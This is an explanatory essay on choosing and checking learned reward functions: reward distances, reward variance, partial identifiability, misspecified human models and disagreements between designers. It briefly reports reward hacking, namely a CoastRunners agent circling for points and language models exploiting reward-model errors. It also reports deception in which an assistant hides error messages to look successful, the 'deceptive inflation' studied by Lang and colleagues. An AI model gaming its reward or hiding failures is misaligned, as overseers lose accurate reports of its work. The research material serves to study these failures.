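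### Equivalent rewards, unequal results

Even with perfect coverage, two rewards at the same distance from the reference can produce different behaviour. In the 2022 Bouncing Balls test by Wulfe and colleagues, the true reward and its shaped version were both at distance 0, but policies trained on them had average returns of 9.61 and 12.0. The difference is about five times its standard error.

The true reward in this task gives the agent credit only when it gets close to its goal. The shaped version also gives credit for progress towards the goal, so the agent gets useful feedback before it first arrives. In Reacher, where the true reward already includes a penalty for distance from the target, shaping did not improve the returns, which were 82.4 for the true reward and 78.4 for the shaped one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

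In Bouncing Balls, even the preference reward, which had the largest DARD distance in the test (0.110), led to a return of 10.8. If one candidate had been an exact copy of the true reward, the rule would have ranked it first or tied for first, but the engineers could still have ended up with the worst policies.

Shaping can determine how close the robot gets to an optimal policy when training is limited. These distances ignore shaping by design, so improving them cannot remove the problem.

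A defender of choosing by distance can reply that this kind of failure is relatively easy to repair. Once engineers have chosen a candidate with the right optimal policies, they can add shaping to make it easier to learn from, or train for longer. A candidate that is easy to learn from but has the wrong optimal policies will still lead the robot to the wrong place.

Wulfe and colleagues' test of 128 random rewards in Reacher gives this reply some support. The rewards with small DARD distances but low returns tended to put a small weight on distance from the target and a large positive weight on reaching it, so they gave little feedback until the arm arrived. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expected policies trained on these rewards to reach high returns with more training.

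Small distances generally went with high returns in this test, but this pattern is less informative than the number of rewards suggests. When the weight on reaching the target was negative, the policy learned to avoid the target, which greatly reduced its true return. The sign of this weight also had a large effect on the distance. Much of the association between distance and return may therefore come from the easy distinction between rewards that encourage the arm to reach the target and rewards that penalise it for doing so.

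### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Research on language models has since explained part of this problem. To align a language model with what people want, developers often train it on scores from a learned reward model. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can still be a poor choice.

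Their explanation is reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among the answers that the language model is currently likely to give. If all these answers get nearly the same reward, training has little basis for making one more likely than another. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected true reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

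where the variance is the average for the language model at the start of training. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

The same thing can happen to the mug robot. Suppose an untrained robot leaves half the mugs on the counter and half on the floor, and almost never reaches the rack.

| Reward | Rack | Counter | Floor | Pearson distance | Variance at the start |
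|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right order, small difference | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong order, large difference | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The distances here give the three outcomes equal weight. The reward with the right order is nearer, and a robot that trained on it for long enough would use the rack. But it gives the robot almost no reason to prefer the counter to the floor. A robot trained on the reward with the wrong order quickly learns to use the counter, which is a real improvement, so if training stops early, the more distant candidate may give the better robot. Multiplying the nearer reward by a constant wouldn't solve this, because its values across all three outcomes are already about as spread out as the true reward's.

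Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward, so the reference was right by construction. They trained five reward models on preferences that came from it. The five training sets contained different proportions of answers from the language model itself, with the rest from a standard data set. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true reward's values together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before training the language model.

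| Reward | Variance at the start | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the standard data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Accuracy ignores how far apart the values are but EPIC doesn't, so a reward distance might have penalized the squeezed reward. A harder problem for the selection rule is that, for the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did. An exact copy of the true reward would be at distance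 0 under any of the distances, yet it would have been the worse choice for a short training run.

Reward variance correlated at 0.834 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the data, and a measure that averaged variance and accuracy correlated at 0.940. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one made to have low variance, so they are better evidence that variance matters than of how much.

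Accuracy on the standard data set was also a poor guide. Reward models that were accurate there but less accurate on the language model's own answers tended to give poor results when used for training. This is the same problem as with coverage, because the answers in the data set were unlike those the reward model would have to score in training.

The best reward also depends on the learner. Razin and colleagues proved that, for some pairs of reward models, a policy learns quickly from one and arbitrarily slowly from the other, and that which one is faster depends on the starting policy. They also trained several language models on four public reward models and found that the best choice varied from one language model to another. A distance to a fixed reference, computed over fixed steps, gives the same ranking for every learner, so that ranking must be wrong for some learners when training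 time is limited.

The proofs about which reward is better assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and the experiments use language models rather than robots. But the random Reacher rewards that gave little feedback before the arm reached the target probably failed for a similar reason. An arm that hardly ever reaches the target gets about the same reward whatever it does.

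### Rewards that fail a new learner

Many algorithms train a reward and a policy together. The policy supplies new behaviour, people or a program judge it, and the algorithm updates the reward. The policy's success can hide faults in the finished reward, as it did with the adversarial rewards in PointMaze. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* studied this problem in 2023 for rewards learned from preferences. The researchers froze each finished reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and scored the original and new policies with the true reward.

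One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The algorithm always collected 2,000 comparisons, but the researchers varied how much the original policy trained between rounds. With more training, the original policy did better and the new policies did worse. The results for each setting come from ten learned rewards, with five new policies for each reward.

The researchers suggest that the data caused this. When the original policy trained for 8 million steps in total, most of its clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps they covered bad, middling and good behaviour. A reward fitted mostly to good running may not help much in training a policy that can't run yet.

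A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, in which the agent had to stay in the inside room. The original policies spent most of their time there, so the data included little about the outside room, and some learned rewards mistakenly gave high values to places in it. Many new policies did much worse than the originals, with returns close to zero, though about as many did much better. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging made the false rewards in the outside room smaller because mistakes that differ between networks partly cancel out.

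A reward distance could help here, as EPIC did with the adversarial rewards, because it doesn't depend on how well the original policy performs. Gleave and colleagues also saved versions of each reward during its training, and found that the EPIC distance and the regret of new policies rose and fell together. These measurements used the mixed coverage that revealed the problem with Mirage. If engineers compared the HalfCheetah rewards only on clips from the well-trained policy, they could miss the errors that make a policy trained from scratch fail.

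The EPIC measurements in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* come from a different, simpler task, in which an agent had to get from the lower left corner of a single room to the lower right. The distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but the new policies did not get significantly worse. This may be because EPIC counts errors all over the room, while the agent only needs to find the corner. The rule could have rejected a later version of the reward that was just as useful as an earlier one. The paper gives no EPIC distances for the HalfCheetah rewards. Those distances would have shown whether EPIC can detect a serious failure of this kind.

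### How long to train on an imperfect reward

Training on a learned reward can first improve a robot's true return and then reduce it. Razin and colleagues saw signs of this when they continued training on their learned reward models. The true reward stopped rising sooner than when they trained on the true reward, and sometimes it fell. Researchers call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is about this problem in trained agents.

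The geometry behind STARC suggests when to stop training. It treats policies as points in a flat-faced solid and rewards as directions. Let θ be the angle between the candidate and the true reward, considering only directions in which policies can differ. At first, training can move the policy straight in the candidate's direction. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, at an angle φ to the candidate's direction.

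The angle between the movement and the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true return must therefore increase as long as

φ + θ < 90°

Suppose θ is 30 degrees. The table shows how much each return changes per unit of movement, with both rewards scaled to length 1.

| Angle φ between movement and candidate | Change in candidate's return | Change in true return, worst case | Change in true return, best case |
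|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

A cautious engineer would stop before the last stage, even though the candidate's return is still rising. But if the true reward lies on the favourable side of the candidate, stopping forgoes a large gain.

We can calculate the angle θ from a measured distance. If we project both rewards onto the directions in which policies can differ and scale them to length 1, the straight-line distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2). A distance of 0.5 gives an angle of about 29 degrees, so training is safe until φ reaches 61 degrees. A distance of 0.2 gives an angle of about 11.5 degrees, so training is safe until φ reaches 78.5 degrees. This supports the selection rule, because the candidate at the smallest angle allows the most training before the guarantee stops holding.

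The direction in which a large neural network policy moves through this solid would be hard to measure. If the engineers can evaluate the true reward on the robot's own steps, they can more simply track the true return during training and keep the best policy. The angle is more useful when the true reward was available only for the original comparison.

The best candidate can therefore change with the amount of training. A less accurate reward with high variance may give better results after a short run, but its errors have more effect as training continues, and an accurate reward is likely to overtake it. Razin and colleagues also found that training with more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward while changing the original language model less.

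### Better distances and policy tests

Distances have improved since Mirage. DARD correctly ordered the two learned rewards in Reacher, which EPIC had reversed, and STARC tracked regret more closely than EPIC did. But Skalse and colleagues measured the regret of exactly optimal policies, so their result doesn't reflect how hard a reward is to learn from. STARC also gives a distance of 0 to the shaped and unshaped rewards in Bouncing Balls. A better distance can therefore help find a candidate with the right optimum, but not one that a particular robot will learn from quickly.

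For this reason, Gleave and colleagues recommend using distances in addition to policy tests, and Wulfe and colleagues warn against relying on distances alone. Engineers with 50 candidates could reject the 45 furthest from the reference and train policies on the other five, which would take a tenth of the training. They could also measure each remaining candidate's reward variance under the robot's starting policy, which requires some sample behaviour but no training. A low variance would be a reason to add shaping or allow more training time before rejecting the candidate.

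The cut-off should be loose, because in the experiments so far distances separated good candidates from bad ones better than they ranked the good ones. A policy test in the training environment can also miss errors that would appear in other environments, so a candidate that does well in the test but is far from the reference is still worth inspecting.

### An experiment that could settle the question

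Most published tests report whether small distances correlate with high returns. An engineer who picks the nearest candidate needs to know how much true return the robot loses as a result. We can express this loss as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst candidates.

In PointMaze with random coverage, the rule picks the regression reward from the four learned candidates. In the training maze this is the best choice, so the loss is 0%. In the test maze the preference reward is better, so the loss is about 5%. When Mirage is added to the candidates, the rule picks it and the loss in the training maze is 99%. With mixed coverage, the rule picks the regression reward again and the loss returns to 0%.

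These figures come from one task with five candidates. A decisive experiment would use several tasks with a known true reward and at least 30 candidates for each, learned by different methods. Many of the candidates should be close to the true reward, where the rule works least well. The researchers should fix the coverage distribution before they train any policies, so they can't adjust it to suit the results.

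They would then train new policies on every candidate, with and without added shaping, for a short, a medium and a very long time. They would repeat this from several random starts and in an environment with changed dynamics. For comparison, they would spend the same computing time on short policy tests and pick the candidate that did best.

If the rule's loss disappeared with longer training or added shaping, the cause would be slow learning, and engineers could keep the rule and change how they train. If the loss stayed the same or grew, the more likely cause would be errors that the distance had missed or given too little weight. The researchers could then add steps from the trained policies to the coverage and recompute the distances. If the rule then picked a better candidate, the original coverage would have caused the loss; otherwise, the most likely cause would be the distance itself.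 If short policy tests found better candidates for the same computing time, even in the changed environment, there would be little reason to use the rule for the final choice where such tests are safe.

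## Can errors in the reference be detected or bounded?

Suppose the true values of the rack, the counter and the floor are again 2, 1 and 0, but the engineers' reference gives them as 2, 0 and 1. A candidate with the true values has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference, so its Pearson distance is also 0.5. A second candidate has the same error as the reference, so its distance is 0. The selection rule picks the second candidate, and the robot puts mugs on the floor whenever the rack is full.

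A better distance wouldn't reveal errors in the reference, because EPIC, DARD and STARC all give a distance of 0 to an exact copy of the reference, including its errors. The chosen candidate is guaranteed to be at most 2e further from the true reward than the best candidate, where e is the reference's error. Here e is 0.5, so the bound is 1, which is the largest possible distance and therefore rules nothing out.

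Unrelated rewards would rarely make the same mistake by chance, but engineers often fit the reference and some of the candidates to the same labels. Suppose each reward equals the true reward plus random errors, and we measure the distance between two rewards by their mean squared difference. The reference and candidate A share an error with variance 4, which comes from their common labels, and each also has its own error with variance 1. Candidate B was fit to other labels and has an unrelated error with variance 3.

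| Candidate | Squared difference from the true reward | Squared difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A, same labels as the reference | 5 | 2 |
| B, other labels | 3 | 8 |

If learned reward A shares an error with the reference, that error cancels when we subtract one from the other, so A can look much nearer to the reference than learned reward B even when B is more accurate. Learning A and the reference with the same algorithm, or under the same assumption about people, can have the same effect.

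### Rewards that data cannot tell apart

More data of the same kind may not reveal the mistake. If the owner always uses the rack when there is room, a million demonstrations fit the values 2, 1, 0 and the values 2, 0, 1 equally well.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. It treats a data source as a function f from rewards to data. If the true reward is R, a learner can at best find some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R). When many rewards satisfy this, the reward is only partially identifiable, and which one the learner returns depends on the algorithm's inductive bias.

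| Data | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with the usual kind of noise, where costly mistakes are rarer | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Scale, impossible steps and, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards |
| Comparisons of clips with the usual kind of noise | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

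A person's mistakes can therefore make the data more informative. Suppose the owner chooses each place with probability proportional to e raised to its value. With values of 2, 1 and 0, the owner uses the rack 67% of the time, the counter 24% and the floor 9%. Under the mistaken reference, the last two figures would be swapped, so enough demonstrations would reveal the error.

Noise also reveals the sizes of rewards. Someone who never errs prefers a rack worth 2 to the counter whether the counter is worth 1 or 1.9. Under the usual formula, a noisy person picks the rack 73% of the time if the counter is worth 1 and 52% if it is worth 1.9. The difference matters if the rack drops 30% of mugs on the floor, because using it is then worth 1.4 on average, which is better than the counter in the first case but worse in the second. But Skalse and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily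 on the exact form of the noise, which engineers only assume.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. This is often true when the robot works in the environment where people gave the data, but it can fail in a new one. A grip on the wet handle holds 90% of the time, so rewards of 1 − x for holding the mug and 9x for dropping it average 0.9 for every x. If soap reduces the probability of holding it to 0.8, the average becomes 0.8 + x, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for rewards that depend on the next state, demonstrations leave the average reward for an action unconstrained wherever the dynamics change.

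They also prove that combining two data sources with different ambiguities narrows down the reward more than using either alone. They suggest using data from several environments, because most sources have similar ambiguities within a single one. One demonstration with the rack full would be enough to distinguish the two mug rewards.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

These results assume that engineers know how a person's behaviour follows from the person's reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Engineers see only the behaviour and have to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

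If the owner leaves a mug on the floor, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The owner wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The owner gets a reward of 1 for each action actually taken and maximises it.
- The owner gets −1 for each action actually taken and always does the worst thing possible.

Every reward fits every behaviour when combined with some planner, and watching a person in more environments doesn't change this. Engineers who maximise an inferred reward can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible choice would cause.

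Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Describing any of the three explanations above takes little more than describing the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

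They conclude that engineers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they fail that can't come from observation alone. Such assumptions may be easy to accept. Few people would object to assuming that owners prefer whole mugs to broken ones. But without them, engineers can't certify a reference from any amount of observed behaviour, and they will often build the same assumptions into the candidates.

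### Wrong models of how people choose

In a 2022 experiment, Knox and colleagues compared two assumptions about how people judge clips. The usual assumption is that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge it by regret, which is how far the actions fall short of optimal ones.

Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed as amounts of money, and then compared pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who showed poor understanding, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

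| Assumption | Prediction error on unseen preferences | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| People choose at random | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| People compare sums of reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| People compare regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The prediction error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The last column shows this average converted back to a probability. The regret model predicted better, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

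Rewards learned under either the regret model or the usual model led to near-optimal policies when the training set had about 180 preferences or more. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues collected part of the data solely to improve the usual model's results, and without that part its policies were worse than random ones.

A wrong assumption about how people form preferences sometimes does little harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. If people compare regret but engineers assume they compare sums of reward, the engineers learn the optimal advantage function, which gives 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to the others. This function has the same optimal policies as the true reward. It is the true reward changed by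 potential shaping and redistribution, both of which STARC ignores.

The danger comes from errors in fitting this function. Suppose the best actions get 0.1 instead of 0 and the task ends when the van reaches its destination. The van can then earn more by driving in a loop forever than by arriving. Taking the highest-valued action in each state avoids this problem, but training a policy with the function as its reward may not.

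Adding a constant to every step can cause the same failure. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so under the usual formula the constant can't be detected from preferences between them. In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent that gets −1 per step hurries to its goal, but one that gets +1 avoids the goal to keep collecting reward. EPIC can't detect this error either, because adding a constant doesn't change the EPIC distance, which is correct for runs that never end. If runs stop at the goal and the comparison covers only the steps before that, a reference with the wrong constant is at distance 0 from the true reward.

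### False beliefs and hidden events

A person's judgement also depends on what they believe will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two clips. One shows a short move to the left, and the other a longer move towards the treasure. The person prefers the move to the left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. A learner that uses the regret model and assumes the person knows how the grid works will infer a large reward at the left edge.

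Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by

sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state)

where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner fits both the rewards and V, so the false belief ends up in V and the inferred goal is still the treasure. They prove that this separation works if some reward function describes the person's preferences over whole futures and the person judges a clip by imagining how it would continue. It also works if the person only adds up the rewards in the clip. The reverse is not true, since a learner that assumes sums or regret will generally infer the wrong reward from a person who uses V.

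People may also miss part of what has already happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages. A user who takes silence as a sign of success will prefer this to an honest report of the same failure. In their model, a person judges a trajectory by the average return of all the trajectories they think may have occurred, rather than by its true return.

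Suppose a camera shows the mug robot's rack looking tidy. The person thinks there is a 90% chance that the mug is in the rack, worth 2, and a 10% chance that it has fallen behind it, worth 0. Both outcomes look the same on camera, so the person values each at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. A reference learned from such judgements ranks a mug hidden behind the rack above a mug on the counter, which is worth 1.

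Lang and colleagues assume that what people see depends only on the state. They prove that if training on such feedback produces a policy that is not truly optimal, the policy has at least one of two faults. It may make people overestimate its results more than an optimal policy would (deceptive inflation), or it may give up some true reward to make a good impression (overjustification), as a mug robot would if it took a detour to show every mug to the camera.

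A correct model of the person's beliefs doesn't always solve this. Let a be the value of a mug in the rack and b the value of a mug behind it. The feedback establishes only that 0.9a + 0.1b = 1.8. This holds if a = 2 and b = 0, but also if a = 1 and b = 9, which would make hiding the mug the best outcome. A second camera behind the rack would remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity remaining under a correct belief model disappears in some settings but allows arbitrarily high regret in others.

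### How far a small modelling error can move the reward

Models of people will never be exact, so it matters whether small errors in them cause only small errors in the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make these models more accurate: adding detail by hand and learning them from data. Neither is much of a safeguard if a tiny remaining error can still make the reward badly wrong.

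*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model of human behaviour predicts and still lead the learner to a reward very far from the true one. The proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data set.

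Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes between rewards. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

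They also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the person's is 0.8. Their formula gives an upper bound of 50 for D, but a model that gave all five actions equal probability could never have a divergence above ln 5, or about 1.6.

Their experiments were more encouraging, because the error in the learned reward fell steadily as the assumed model got closer to the person's behaviour. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the dynamics or were still learning. They also fitted a policy to the play of ten real people, who often failed to allow for gravity. But the reward in each task had only one unknown number, such as the location of the landing pad.

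*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is more pessimistic. It allows any reward function and measures errors with a STARC distance, scaled from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues had used the squared distance between parameters, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that rewards can be very dissimilar even when such a distance is small.

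For example, an owner who values the counter 0.01 more than the floor chooses it 50.25% of the time under the usual noise model. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, the learner infers the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from the true reward. The 2024 paper proves that any continuous model of behaviour has this weakness. The owner hardly cares where the mug goes, so the mistake loses little reward in absolute terms, but the STARC distance is still 1 because it is relative to what the robot could gain or lose.

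Even a small error in the discount factor can change which behavior the learned reward favors. Suppose the learner assumes 0.9 and returns a reward that includes shaping with a potential of 500 in the kitchen. Entering the kitchen earns a bonus of 450 and each later step there loses 50, so the total for entering and staying is zero at a discount factor of 0.9. If the correct factor is 0.91, the total is a loss of about 56, and the robot may avoid the kitchen. The paper proves that with any error in the discount factor or the assumed dynamics, however small, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. A wrong estimate of how noisy the person is does no harm, because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly.

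These theorems concern the errors that are consistent with the data. An algorithm that favours small rewards is unlikely to add a potential of 500, so typical errors may be much smaller. Engineers can also rule out the bad cases by restricting the possible rewards, for instance to those with a single unknown landing position. This works only if the restricted set contains the true reward, and engineers can't check that by comparing a reference with candidates from the same set.

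### References written by hand

Engineers who don't trust a learned reference can write one themselves, but written rewards can also be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent got a high score by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the course.

In 2021, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. If a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, that risk is 1 in 6. A car trained on it would still drive if one trip in seven ended in a crash. Such checks require only a judgement about an extreme case, not a reference reward. They can show that a reference is wrong, but a reference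 that passes may still have other errors.

In 2023, Serena Booth and colleagues studied experts who designed rewards by trial and error, which is common practice. The experts changed a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and tried again. Some of the rewards suited one learning algorithm but not others. The experts also tended to score each state and action by how good it seemed in itself, although the agent maximises total reward over time.

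Suppose a designer wants a robot to put a mug in a rack. Holding the mug seems better than leaving it on the table, so the designer might give a reward of 1 for every step with the mug in the gripper and 5 for putting it in the rack. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the mug forever is worth 10, so the robot never puts it down. An engineer who uses this reward as a reference will favour candidates that make the same mistake. Inverse Reward Design reduces this risk by treating a written reward as evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind, whereas a distance counts every reward value it covers, including those for situations the designer didn't consider.

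### Agreement between models that share errors

Agreement between several learned rewards and the reference, as in the argument from clusters, may not show that the reference is correct, because they may all share the same errors. *Helping or Herding?* found in 2023 that combining several reward models made it harder for a language model to exploit their errors but did not prevent it, because all the models shared some of the errors. Combining models that differed from the earliest stage of training worked better than combining models that differed only in the last stage.

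Comparing models can reveal errors that come from chance, as in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), but not the errors the models share, which Hahami and colleagues warned about in 2026.

We can calculate how misleading agreement can be. Suppose each model again has a shared error with a variance of 4 and an error of its own with a variance of 1. The average of 25 models then has a squared error of

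4 + 1/25 = 4.04

Suppose the reference reward is the average of 25 models, and each model's error has a shared part, with a squared value of 4, and an independent part, with a variance of 1. The expected squared error of the average is then 4 + 1/25 = 4.04. Engineers can see only the differences between the models, which reflect the independent part, so they would estimate the squared error at 1/25 = 0.04, about a hundred times too low. Training more models would make the estimate even more misleading, because it would shrink toward zero while the true squared error stayed above 4.

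### Checks that give a bound

Engineers can bound the error in a reference reward only with information that was not used to build the reference. Three kinds of check can provide this information, each under different assumptions.

| Check | What it limits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | The reference's error on the labelled situations | The labellers see everything that matters, and the situations resemble those the robot will reach |
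| Held-out consequences | The harm done by one policy in one environment | The measured outcome reflects the goal, and conditions stay the same |
| Independent methods | The reference's average error | The methods' errors are unrelated |

To get fresh labels, people score a random sample of situations not used to fit the reference. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the reference has a correlation of 0.95 with 100 of these labels. If both sets of values roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.93 to 0.97, which puts e between about 0.13 and 0.19. The order of two candidates is then certain only if their distances to the reference differ by more than about 0.38. A check of this size can therefore reject very bad candidates but can't rank good ones.

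Random errors by the labellers make e look larger than it is, which is safe, but mistakes they share with the reference make it look smaller. So if the original labellers could not see behind the rack, the new ones should be given a view behind it.

Rare errors require far more labels. If 300 random situations reveal no serious error, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such situations contain one. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 labels without a serious error. As with Mirage, adding the situations that the reference or a candidate scores highest is more efficient. The engineers should report the results for these situations separately because they are not a random sample.

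Held-out consequences are outcomes that nobody used in training, such as the number of broken mugs after a month. If a robot makes 100 trips without breaking a mug, its breakage rate per trip is below about 3% with 95% confidence. These outcomes are the most direct evidence about harm, and they don't depend on any model of how people choose. But collecting them requires a robot safe enough to run, and they cover only the trained policy. A count of broken mugs also misses whatever else the owner cares about.

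People's later choices can also serve as held-out evidence. Knox and colleagues decided between their two models of choice by testing how well each predicted unseen preferences, which engineers can do without knowing the true reward. Better predictions support one model over another, but two rewards can predict the same choices and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

If two rewards are learned by independent methods, the difference between them can be used to estimate their error. When their errors are unrelated, their expected squared difference is the sum of their expected squared errors, so it is at least as large as the squared error of either. In the example with variances, the squared difference between the reference and candidate B is 8, which is above the reference's squared error of 5. The squared difference between the reference and candidate A is only 2, because those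 two share an error.

With three independent rewards, engineers can estimate the error of each. Suppose a third reward, C, has a squared difference of 7 from the reference and 5 from B. The squared error of the reference is then

(8 + 7 − 5) / 2 = 5

This calculation requires putting the rewards on a common scale and removing harmless differences such as shaping. If two of the three rewards share an error, the result will be wrong, and this may not be apparent from the three numbers. As with clusters, the methods should therefore have as little in common as possible.

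If two references are far apart, they can't both be close to the true reward, even if they aren't independent. Engineers can also repeat the selection with each reference. If the same candidate is chosen every time, an error that affects only one reference can't have decided the result. If the choice changes, they should keep both candidates for further tests and look at the situations on which the references differ.

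### When designers disagree about the goal

All of these checks assume there is one true reward. But designers may want different things, and Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Some disagreements are about facts. One designer may prefer the floor to the counter because she thinks the counter is covered in oil. In Marklund and Van Roy's terms, she has the same rewards as her colleagues but a different V, and checking the counter will resolve the disagreement. If she still prefers the floor when everyone agrees on the facts, more labels won't resolve it.

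Averaging the labels can hide such a disagreement. Suppose half the team gives the rack, the counter and the floor values of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half gives them 2, 0 and 1. The average is 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which is at a Pearson distance of 0.26 from each half's values. This is almost the best possible compromise, since the two halves are 0.5 apart and no reward can be closer than 0.25 to both. Yet a robot trained on the average gets the same reward for using the counter as for using the floor, although everyone on the team prefers one to the other.

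It is better to keep a separate reference for each side and compute every candidate's distance to both.

| Candidate | Distance to the first designer's reward | Distance to the second designer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The team can drop C, because B is closer to both designers' rewards. The choice between A and B depends on how much weight each designer's wishes should have, which the distances don't measure. They also don't measure how strongly each designer would object to a candidate. The first designer might find B slightly annoying while the second finds A unacceptable, so the team should discuss what a robot trained on each candidate would do.

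A team could instead plan with both rewards and give each a probability of 0.5. Because neither designer is mistaken, these probabilities would be voting weights, and the team would have no reason to change them as it gathered more evidence.

Some conflicts disappear if the robot doesn't have to treat everyone alike. A robot sold to many households can use a different reference in each. In a shared kitchen, the people who live there can decide where mugs should go when the rack is full. Until they do, the robot could leave the mugs on the living-room table, if each side prefers this to the outcome it objects to.
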